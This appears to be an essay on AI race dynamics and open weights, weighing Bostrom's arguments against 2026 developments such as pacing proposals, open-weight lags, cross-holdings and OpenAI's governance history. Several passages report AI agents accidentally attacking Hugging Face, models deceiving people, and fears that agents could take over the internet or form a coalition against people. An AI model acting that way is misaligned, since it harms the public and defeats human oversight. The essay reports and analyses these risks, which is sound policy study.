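None of the leading companies has obviously gained a long lead over the others by keeping its weights private. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched both Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. The large advances of April also came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company deciding whether it could pause would have had to worry about its closed rival well before it worried about Zhipu.

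Release dates are only a rough guide, because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Progress can also come in jumps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. AISI had not yet published results on that network for other companies' newest models, so the test doesn't show how far ahead OpenAI was.

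Converting the race model's units into months gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose that complete safety takes six months of extra work, as in Bostrom's example, that each month adds equally to safety, and that the enmity is 0.8. A company with a four-month lead has a gap of 4/6 and chooses a safety level of 0.83. A company with a one-month lead chooses 0.21. If openness eliminated the lead, safety would fall by 0.83 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. Openness therefore does the most damage when a company has a long lead, and in late 2026 it was not clear that any company had one.

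Whether openness makes the race more dangerous depends largely on who publishes. When Moonshot releases weights, it gives other followers a better model to work with, but it doesn't bring OpenAI and Anthropic any closer together. If OpenAI published its newest science and code, Anthropic and Google could use them immediately. Bostrom's argument applies much more directly to that case, which is now rare, than to most of the open-weight releases people argue about.

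Still, the lag of open-weight models matters if the leading companies want to slow down together. A joint pause by the closed companies could last only until the best open-weight developers caught up, which would take four to seven months by the cyber estimates, about as long as the extra safety work in Bostrom's example. Open-weight developers might take longer during a pause, because those that train on closed models' answers would have nothing new to copy. But any closed company that published its latest methods would shorten the pause for all of them.

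### The 2026 debate about slowing down

Until 2026, mostly theorists discussed the option to pause. In June of that year, Lawfare reported, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. The company did not think a pause by one lab would achieve much, because it would change which lab was ahead without creating the wider deliberation that was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

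The accidental attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made the subject more urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training models in response, and that Altman said developers might have to pace themselves while society adapted. More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to slow development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) noted one criticism, that the signatories' own companies could in theory just stop. They don't because they face the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, in which each company may prefer that everybody slows down but does worse if it slows down alone.

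Amodei set out a fuller case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He uses "pacing" to mean improving models more slowly rather than stopping.

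Amodei's view of what developers would do with the extra time supports an important part of Bostrom's argument. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act for themselves and sometimes deceive people, so researchers have something relevant to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

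A year or two is much longer than the leading companies' head start. If they are six months ahead of everyone else, they could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before their pursuers caught up. Either way, they would reach any given capability only six months later. To gain more time without losing the lead, they would need their pursuers to slow down too. Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, but that seems possible only if China joins in or something else, such as export controls on chips, slows Chinese developers.

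The same arithmetic makes the timing of a slowdown important. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing recommended moving quickly to AGI and saving any pause for just afterwards, when he expects safety research to progress fastest. Amodei wants to slow down now. If researchers can learn as much from today's models as he thinks, they could use the time well. But companies that use up their lead now may have none left when they need to add the final controls.

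Amodei's worry about the race has little to do with open weights. In July, he wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that his primary concern was an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. In November he called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted to slow it down and proposed a law to limit the speed of progress. He also conceded in his second essay on pacing that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. A closed developer can therefore speed up the race without publishing anything.

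Altman agreed with Amodei on the day the first essay appeared, and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his promise to give independent evaluators similar access. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind agreed too, while Nvidia's Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before. Agreeing publicly is easy, and Lawfare had already published a warning that antitrust law might prevent competitors from coordinating a pause.

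Some critics doubted the companies' motives. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the proposal might be sincere but thought the frontier labs would also gain strategically from time to catch up with the effects of their own models' advances. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. These doubts don't refute Amodei, because a slowdown can benefit both the companies and everyone else, but they give outsiders a reason to want evidence that the companies have slowed down and are using the time to work on safety.

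Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a problem for both Bostrom and Amodei. He asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, before the lead decides anything. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also affect who has power. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became strong enough to outweigh all of these. The figures for open-weight models show how long one model takes to match another in tests, but they can't show whether four months would be enough to win a war or make a superintelligence safe.

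### Whether cheap open models slow the race

Some people think openness could slow the race. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), a reply to Amodei's first essay, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have to release Claude Fable's weights on the day it went on sale, and OpenAI would have to do the same with GPT-6 Astra. Gold expects the frontier labs to help write any other kind of regulation, and thinks the rules would protect them from smaller competitors that can't afford the lawyers.

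He doesn't explain why his law would slow progress, but the likely reason is that if anyone can host a new model as soon as it goes on sale, its developer earns less from it and has less to spend on the next. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) provides some support for this, reporting that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors dislike the economics of free weights. So far, though, investment in the industry has kept growing despite competition from open models.

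Even if the law worked as Gold hopes, the race would become both slower and closer. Every rival would get the leader's best product on the day of its release. Safety researchers would have more years to work, but whoever was ahead at the end would have less time to pause before being overtaken. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

The bigger problem is that Gold exempts models that a company keeps for its own use. A company could avoid the law by not selling its best model, though Gold says there is nothing in the law to game or dodge. It could use that model to design the next one, which is what worries Amodei about recursive self-improvement, and sell a weaker model for revenue. Investors who expect enormous profits from the first superintelligence might still fund such a company. The law could therefore slow the part of the race that outsiders can see and lead companies to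 carry out the most dangerous part in private.

Hedlin wants to make open models profitable, whereas Gold's law would slow the race by making models less profitable. He asks the American government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This would probably speed up development, but he thinks it would also make it easier for the United States and China to agree on safeguards and pacing. As long as most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, an American proposal to restrict them could look like an attempt to hobble China's industry. If both countries had capable open-weight models, they would be making similar promises.

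This would help most if the two governments reached an agreement before either country published a model too dangerous to release. Otherwise the United States would have paid for more developers near the frontier, and the leading companies would have even less time to pause.

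## Whether openness spreads power

In the race model, extra developers near the front usually add to the danger, but many advocates of openness worry more about having too few. Elon Musk made their argument for OpenAI in a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes. He said the best defence against misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group would have a superpower that everyone else lacked. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) recounts the underlying idea that many competing AI systems would check one another, much as people work together to stop criminals.

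Altman had suggested something slightly different in an email to Musk that May (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. He suggested that the technology could then belong to the world through a non-profit. This proposal was about ownership, and a non-profit could carry it out without publishing any code. A friend at OpenAI laughed in 2023 when Greenspun asked whether he could download the source code.

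Others still hold Musk's view. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, complains that American labs are building in silos, as Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO*. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, which publishes model weights, argues that who controls AI matters more than who builds the best model. Mozilla points to a New Zealand broadcaster that builds its own Māori speech models, and to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

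In August 2026 Altman also told the podcaster David Senra that he was worried a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, and that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future". *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he also fears AI escaping human control, but thinks this fear could concentrate power, because frightened people may give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a dig at Amodei. Altman wanted society's choices to steer AI, which a company can say whether or not it shares its weights, and he was not offering to publish OpenAI's best models.

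### Computing power or the last idea

Bostrom agrees with Musk that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Who would benefit instead depends on which resources are scarce.

Once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Rich people and companies can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. A secret breakthrough is less predictable, and Bostrom thinks a small group is more likely to make one than to acquire most of the world's chips. Open science would therefore tend to give influence to existing governments, elites and ordinary people roughly in proportion to the wealth and power they already have. This would not make power more equal, though someone who distrusts AI labs might still prefer it.

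The result could be very different if the world already had more than enough computing power and lacked only an idea. A small group that had read everyone else's published work might then come up with that idea.

Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − *e*^(−*ry*), and a team of *n* researchers who share their results finds it with probability *q* = 1 − *e*^(−*nry*). Success requires all the ideas, so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

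The table assumes one year of work on ideas that would each take one person ten years on average, so *ry* = 0.1. This gives *p* = 0.095 and, for a team of ten, *q* = 0.632.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 10% | About 13,000 times |

Under closed development, each group has to find all five ideas by itself, so larger groups have an overwhelming advantage. If researchers publish the first four, a team of ten is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed as one person. Suppose the world has one such team and 90 people working alone. With five ideas missing and nobody sharing, the chance that any of the 90 succeeds within the year is about 0.07 percent. With one idea missing, the odds are nine to one that one of the 90 finds it before the team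 does.

Large companies and national projects probably represent existing powers better than what Bostrom calls "a guy in a garage" does, so he can't say whether openness would strengthen or weaken those powers. The garage scenario also requires the winner to stop being open. If a small group published the last idea like the earlier ones, everyone could use it, so the group would have to keep it secret or act on it before anyone else could.

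### Who owns the computing power

Computing power currently looks like the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls growth in computing power the key physical trend behind frontier progress. Someone with a good idea would still need a great many chips to train a leading model.

Bostrom described computing power in 2017 as fairly widely distributed, including internationally. That is much less true of the chips used for AI today. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computers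 they rent abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, mostly from these large companies and other cloud providers. If the two labs published their science and code, they would lose their main advantage over the companies they rent from. Four of the five largest owners of computing power signed the July letter in favour of open weights, as one would expect if openness shifts power towards whoever has the chips.

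OpenAI used, but didn't necessarily own, perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Even with Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half, which left plenty for other developers and people running open models. That could change quickly. In one illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast and describes its estimates of what each lab uses as tentative.

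Access to chips remains unequal even when a model's weights are free. A university with 500 H100s could run the same open model as Google, but Google's chips could run about 10,000 times as many copies. If AI systems come to do most research or office work, the number of copies an organization can run may matter as much as who has access to the model.

Chips aren't the only factor, though. Chinese developers have come within a few months of the frontier with a small share of the world's supply. Smuggling, rented computers and distillation may explain part of this, but good engineering and published research must have helped too.

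### Concentration in paid services

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that three providers account for about 88 percent of American companies' use of language models through paid programming interfaces. Kostanyan cites this estimate as a reason to want open weights. For mid-2025, Menlo put Anthropic at 32 percent, OpenAI at 25 and Google at 20, a total of 77 percent, according to the National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, so they are weak evidence that concentration rose.

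Another venture capital firm, a16z, found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of companies' spending on models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey ranks the company it invested in first. But both surveys suggest that a few closed providers dominate business use.

The leader of this market can still lose market share. According to Menlo, OpenAI's share fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025, although only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the previous year. Competition between closed companies can therefore limit the power of any one of them, but it doesn't give customers control of a model.

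On OpenRouter, by contrast, the four big American labs had only 23 percent of the traffic by July 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) warns that OpenRouter has a limited set of users and models, and that its figures overrepresent models without a paid interface elsewhere. Menlo's estimate has the opposite bias, because it covers paid interfaces and would miss a company that runs an open model on its own machines.

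### Dependence on Chinese models

Longpre and colleagues studied how concentrated open models are, using data on 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day, and often excluded models more than a year old because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, led hobbyists and online communities to make their own versions. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share from about 20 percent to more than half. Openness spread activity in this period, though most of the newcomers were adapting other people's models. In 2025 the researchers saw signs of renewed concentration, this time around DeepSeek and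 Alibaba's Qwen.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones had 723 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and 69 percent of the new adapted models that appeared on Hugging Face in February were built on it. Automated systems inflate the download counts, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one. But Lambert and Brand found the same trend in the other usage data they could get.

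Developers in other countries have also come to rely on Chinese models. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) describes a study by a South Korean think tank. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published in the first eight months of 2026, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models and 35.9 percent on American ones. The American share was 79.5 percent in 2023.

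According to a summary of a Hugging Face report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 started from Chinese models. Many of these were conversions to a new file format or a particular chip, so the figure overstates how much new American work builds on Chinese models.

According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), 44 percent of research papers from 2026 that relied on a single family of language models used an open-weight one, and about half of those used Qwen. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9 percent of the single-family papers, and gpt-oss in 0.7 percent. The study warns against reading the growth of open weights as a broad movement towards open science.

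Qwen's users are in the same position as Llama's were. They can keep their copies, but Alibaba decides what happens to the next model. Kostanyan also raises the possibility of censorship. Users can retrain a model to answer questions it avoids, but they may not notice subtler omissions, especially without the training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

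This dependence may not last. The lead in downloads of open language models passed from the French company Mistral to Meta's Llama and then to the Chinese developers within about two years. South Korean developers who use Qwen today could switch again if a better free model appeared.

Publishing weights is partly a way for China to become less dependent on other countries. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that open development broadens participation and makes the country's industry more resilient to American restrictions. A Qwen release can therefore make China less dependent on the United States while making South Korea more dependent on China. In both countries, far more people control a capable model than if Alibaba had kept it private, but the ability to build the next leading model has spread much less.

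### When many powers are more dangerous than one

Musk's argument depends on the assumption that many powers are safer than one. Bostrom thinks this conflates two outcomes. In one, a small group captures the future, so that hardly anybody else's preferences shape it. In the other, there is a singleton, a single highest authority that could answer to a few people or to everyone. The table gives an example of each combination.

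| | A few people decide | Many people decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singleton | One dictator rules the world | A democratic world federation |
| Several independent powers | Rival dictators divide the world | Separate democracies govern themselves |

Someone could oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level for the whole world. Bostrom expects openness to make both less likely, except when one final idea is decisive. He finds the lower chance of capture attractive but thinks the lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic".

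His main reason is that attack may be easier than defence. Suppose that advances in biology make it cheap to create an organism that devastates the natural environment, while protecting against it remains prohibitively expensive. If there were many independent powers, he would expect somebody to release it eventually, by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or out of a wish to destroy the world. If each power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year, five powers have about a 61 percent chance of getting through a century without a release, while a hundred powers have a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

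Nobody knows whether biology will develop that way. But Bostrom points out that the same problem could arise with cyberattacks, drones or something that superintelligent AI might invent. If the world can't coordinate, its safety depends on none of these technologies favouring the attacker too strongly.

He also worries about digital minds that can suffer. Their owners would have an incentive to keep making copies until one more copy earned no more than it cost to run. If one country passed laws to protect these minds, companies could move the software to a more permissive country. A singleton could set a rule that applied everywhere, but it would have to care about digital minds.

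### Many AIs with the same flaw

Musk hoped that good AI systems would restrain bad ones. Bostrom replies that AIs built from the same code might all go wrong together. Suppose an AI design has a 10 percent chance of a serious control flaw. If five developers create separate designs, the chance that all five have one is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same design, the chance is 10 percent. Separate designs make it more likely that at least one AI is dangerous (about 41 percent), but some of the others would probably be sound and might be able to contain it.

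Openness encourages more developers to build AI but also makes it easier for them to copy one another, so Bostrom doesn't know whether it would produce more variety overall. There is some reason to worry about copying, because developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen by late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Further training can remove a flaw inherited from Qwen in some of these models, but only if somebody notices the flaw or removes it by chance.

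Kostanyan makes the opposite argument about closed services. He compares them to a field planted with a single variety of corn, where one disease can spread through the whole crop, and says that a flaw or outage at one lab would affect every business that relies on it. This is a good argument for variety, but it supports openness only if people use it to build different things. The 170,000 versions of Qwen, for example, may share many of the same weaknesses.

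Even well-designed AIs with different goals might not protect people. Bostrom notes that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. AI systems could also interact in unplanned ways, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash", or form a coalition against people.

In the most hopeful version, AIs with different goals compete to serve people, as companies compete for customers. Bostrom thinks this would probably need a state strong enough to enforce the law against the AIs. Without one, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to side with a stronger power for safety. If a variety of AIs did help, a single developer could build several and keep them evenly matched, but they might be too similar to catch each other's failures.

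### The fear of central control

People who fear central control can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. Bostrom explains why a well-run singleton could prevent certain disasters, but not how to ensure it is well run. When there are several independent powers, people under a bad government may get help from another country or escape to one, but a bad singleton would leave them nowhere to go. Someone who thinks a singleton would most likely come about through capture by a small group might reasonably prefer the risks of many powers.

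*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes a more political objection. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that AI company leaders use warnings of catastrophe to cast themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians, a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and "concentrated decision-making authority". Meanwhile, he says, the public pays less attention to harms that AI already causes, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

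His argument is a good reason to distrust a company that presents itself as the safe choice to control AI. It is weaker against Bostrom's example of the organism, whose danger doesn't depend on AI executives' motives. It also applies to chip owners and publishers of free models as well as closed companies, since they too have their own interests.

For people who mainly fear governments, the kind of openness matters too. Openness about capabilities can make a government takeover easier, but publishing the science and code makes one harder by spreading development across many groups and countries, which leaves less for any one government to seize. Bostrom adds that publishing might also foster a research culture more hostile to government or corporate control. But he doesn't count this as a clear advantage, since whether a government takeover would be bad depends on who would otherwise control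 advanced AI.

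## How developers can bind themselves and each other

A single developer can break a norm of either closed or open development, so people who fear that too many actors will have powerful AI and people who fear that too few will both need developers to keep to the norm they choose. If nine of ten capable developers keep their weights private and the tenth publishes its weights, everyone has access to a capable model. If nine publish their methods and the tenth does not, the tenth has the others' discoveries as well as its own.

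Secrecy is harder to detect than publication. Anyone can see a release of weights on the day it happens, but outsiders may notice a hidden advance only when a developer gains a lead they can't explain. They may not notice even the lead if the company sells a weaker model and keeps its best one for research.

Academic scientists have kept up a norm of openness with little policing. Bostrom cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1942 that scientists give their findings to the community and keep only the recognition. They earn it by publishing, so the norm rewards those who follow it. Bostrom notes that universities have nevertheless taken out more patents, mainly in fields close to business. Frontier AI is now very close to business, so recognition alone is unlikely to keep it open.

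### The most optimistic developer decides

A norm of closure has to withstand the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, ten developers each had a separate 10 percent chance of misjudging a release, which made a 65 percent chance that at least one would publish. For *N* developers, each with a chance *p* of error, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if every developer is unselfish and unbiased. Each developer's estimate of the benefit is the true value plus a random error. The errors may cancel out on average, but the developer with the highest estimate acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

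The formula treats the developers' errors as independent. If all ten developers trusted the same faulty safety test, they would all make the mistake or none would, and the chance of a release would be only 10 percent. Real developers share some tests and read the same research, so the true figure is probably between 10 percent and the formula's result.

Developers could reduce the problem without talking to one another if each demanded a margin of safety before releasing a model. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin for a simple case in which the true benefits and the developers' errors in estimating them both follow a bell curve. A lone developer should release a model if it estimates the benefit to be above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error for each of two developers, and to 1 times the typical error for each of four. The table shows the chance that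 at least one of four developers releases a model, assuming the same kind of errors.

| True value of the release | Each releases if its estimate is above 0 | Each waits for an estimate above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (harmful) | 50% | 9% |
| +1 (beneficial) | More than 99% | 94% |

The margin stops most harmful releases and few beneficial ones. But if one of the four developers ignores it, the chance of the harmful release goes back up to 21 percent. Each developer also has to estimate how many others could release a similar model, which is hard when companies keep their best models private.

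The ten developers could reduce this risk by voting. If they released a model only when at least six of them judged it safe, the chance of wrongly approving it would fall to about 1 in 6,800, again assuming independent errors. American microbiologists reached a comparable decision by consensus in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. But the scientists were only postponing experiments, whereas an AI company that waits may lose its customers.

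It isn't obvious who should get a vote on whether a project goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea and never prepared for it. Leaving them out tilts the result towards going ahead. A vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who decided against building such models, along with nearly everyone who would bear the risk.

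*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disputes the whole argument and says people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissenters have often done good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against it. They reply that other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act alone, in which case the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. With open weights, those pressures vary by company. A company that earns its money from a closed model has a reason to withhold even a safe model, while one that sells chips has a reason to favour even a risky release. The curse therefore can't show that there are too many releases overall, but it is a better guide to the few models that could do enormous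 and irreversible harm.

The reverse problem arises when any one party can block a project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of five countries can veto a resolution. Similarly, any leading developer can block a slowdown that works only if all of them join.

### Bostrom's tools for rivals

Bostrom suggests that developers could own stock in each other, form joint research ventures and pledge to collaborate. Each of these would make a rival's success less threatening. In a note, he also suggests adding a neutral third party to monitor progress.

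Cross-holdings are stakes that rivals own in each other. In the earlier example of a race for a prize worth 100, running a safety test was worth 50 to a company. Skipping it was worth 57, because that raised the company's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, at a 5 percent risk of destroying everything. Now suppose the company and its only rival each own 20 percent of the other, so the winner keeps 80 and the loser gets 20. Running the test is still worth 50, but skipping it is worth about 53, so the company still skips it. It prefers to run the test only if each company owns more than about 37 percent of the other.

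Holdings that large would come close to a merger. Existing holdings are smaller, and usually only one company owns shares in the other. Google, for example, develops Gemini but also owns shares in Anthropic, so it gains something if Claude wins. Anthropic has no similar reason to want Gemini to win. Shares also do little to reassure a rival that cares more about power than money.

A joint research venture goes further, because the partners own the result together and have no reason to race each other to it. But they have to share their methods, and if they fall out, each leaves with the other's knowledge. Their capabilities could then be closer than before, which would make a race between them more dangerous.

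A pledge changes a company's incentives only if breaking it hurts the company. The company may lose staff, customers or goodwill, but it can lose much more by falling behind. In the July 2026 statement on pacing, employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to the same statement, the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026).

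A monitor could help companies that would slow down if they knew others were doing the same. Bostrom suggests it could also help them coordinate at key moments and settle disputes. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, developers took more risks when they knew one another's capabilities. So a monitor might do best to report whether each company has kept its promises, without revealing how good its models are.

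In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. They would check its training processes as well as its finished models, report incidents and verify that it followed its own safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei says that by November evaluators had started work and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged other companies to take similar steps. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisors, a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can end their access. Evaluators at one company also can't tell it what its rivals are doing.

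### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI is a good test of whether a developer can bind itself, because it promised a lot early on. Its founding statement of December 2015 set the goal of advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without any need to make money. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The legal document that created the non-profit said more cautiously that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

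OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, kept the goal of benefiting humanity but weakened the promise of openness. OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and said its primary duty was to humanity. It also expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, but to share more of its safety research. Bostrom had recommended a similar combination the year before.

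The charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If two developers made this promise and trusted each other to keep it, the one behind would have less reason to cut corners.

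OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. Bostrom remarks in a note that most groups probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented, whether or not they are. A company that sees itself this way will rarely conclude that it should help a competitor. In late 2026, OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, whose model led the public rankings. OpenAI could say that the condition had not been met, and no rival had a contract that would let it dispute that in court.

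### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its non-profit, to raise money. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit. This resembled a windfall clause in which the public's share rose to 100 percent once investors had received their maximum.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the company's leaders, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A board with full legal authority over a company may be unable to use it if employees and investors can take the company's value elsewhere.

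OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the profit caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove directors.

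Whether the public gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the old caps added up to $1 trillion and that investors and employees had first claim on the money. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules, but would get $130 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but would get $2.6 trillion from its stake. The Foundation also received a right to further shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the second case. The new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but probably worse if it makes the enormous profits that Bostrom's principle is meant to share.

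Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, and the non-profit's board was supposed to decide when OpenAI had built it. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any developed after AGI.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish research and share patents (2015) | Probably nobody, as the wording left OpenAI free to choose | OpenAI published less and less from 2019 |
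| Use the non-profit's assets for its mission (2015) | State attorneys general, and perhaps donors | It kept control of the company, on new terms |
| Use influence over AGI for everyone's benefit (2018) | The board, and attorneys general where charity law applies | Too general for an easy test |
| Help a rival close to AGI (2018) | Only OpenAI's own board | OpenAI kept competing |
| Give profits above the caps to the non-profit (2019) | The non-profit | Replaced in 2025 with shares |

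The attorneys general also obtained conditions that require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions, and that allow a committee of the Foundation to stop a release. These conditions give public officials something specific to enforce, which the founding statement did not, but they still rely on officials who are willing to confront a very large local employer.

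### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, a co-founder, tried to enforce OpenAI's original promises himself. He had put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, of going behind his back to turn it towards making money. His legal claims included breach of charitable trust, or using a charity's assets for a purpose other than the one they were given for.

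On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims. Fortune (2026) reports that the jurors found Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. SFist (2026) notes that Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach its mission failed for the same reason. A separate antitrust question about how OpenAI and Microsoft had raised money remained open.

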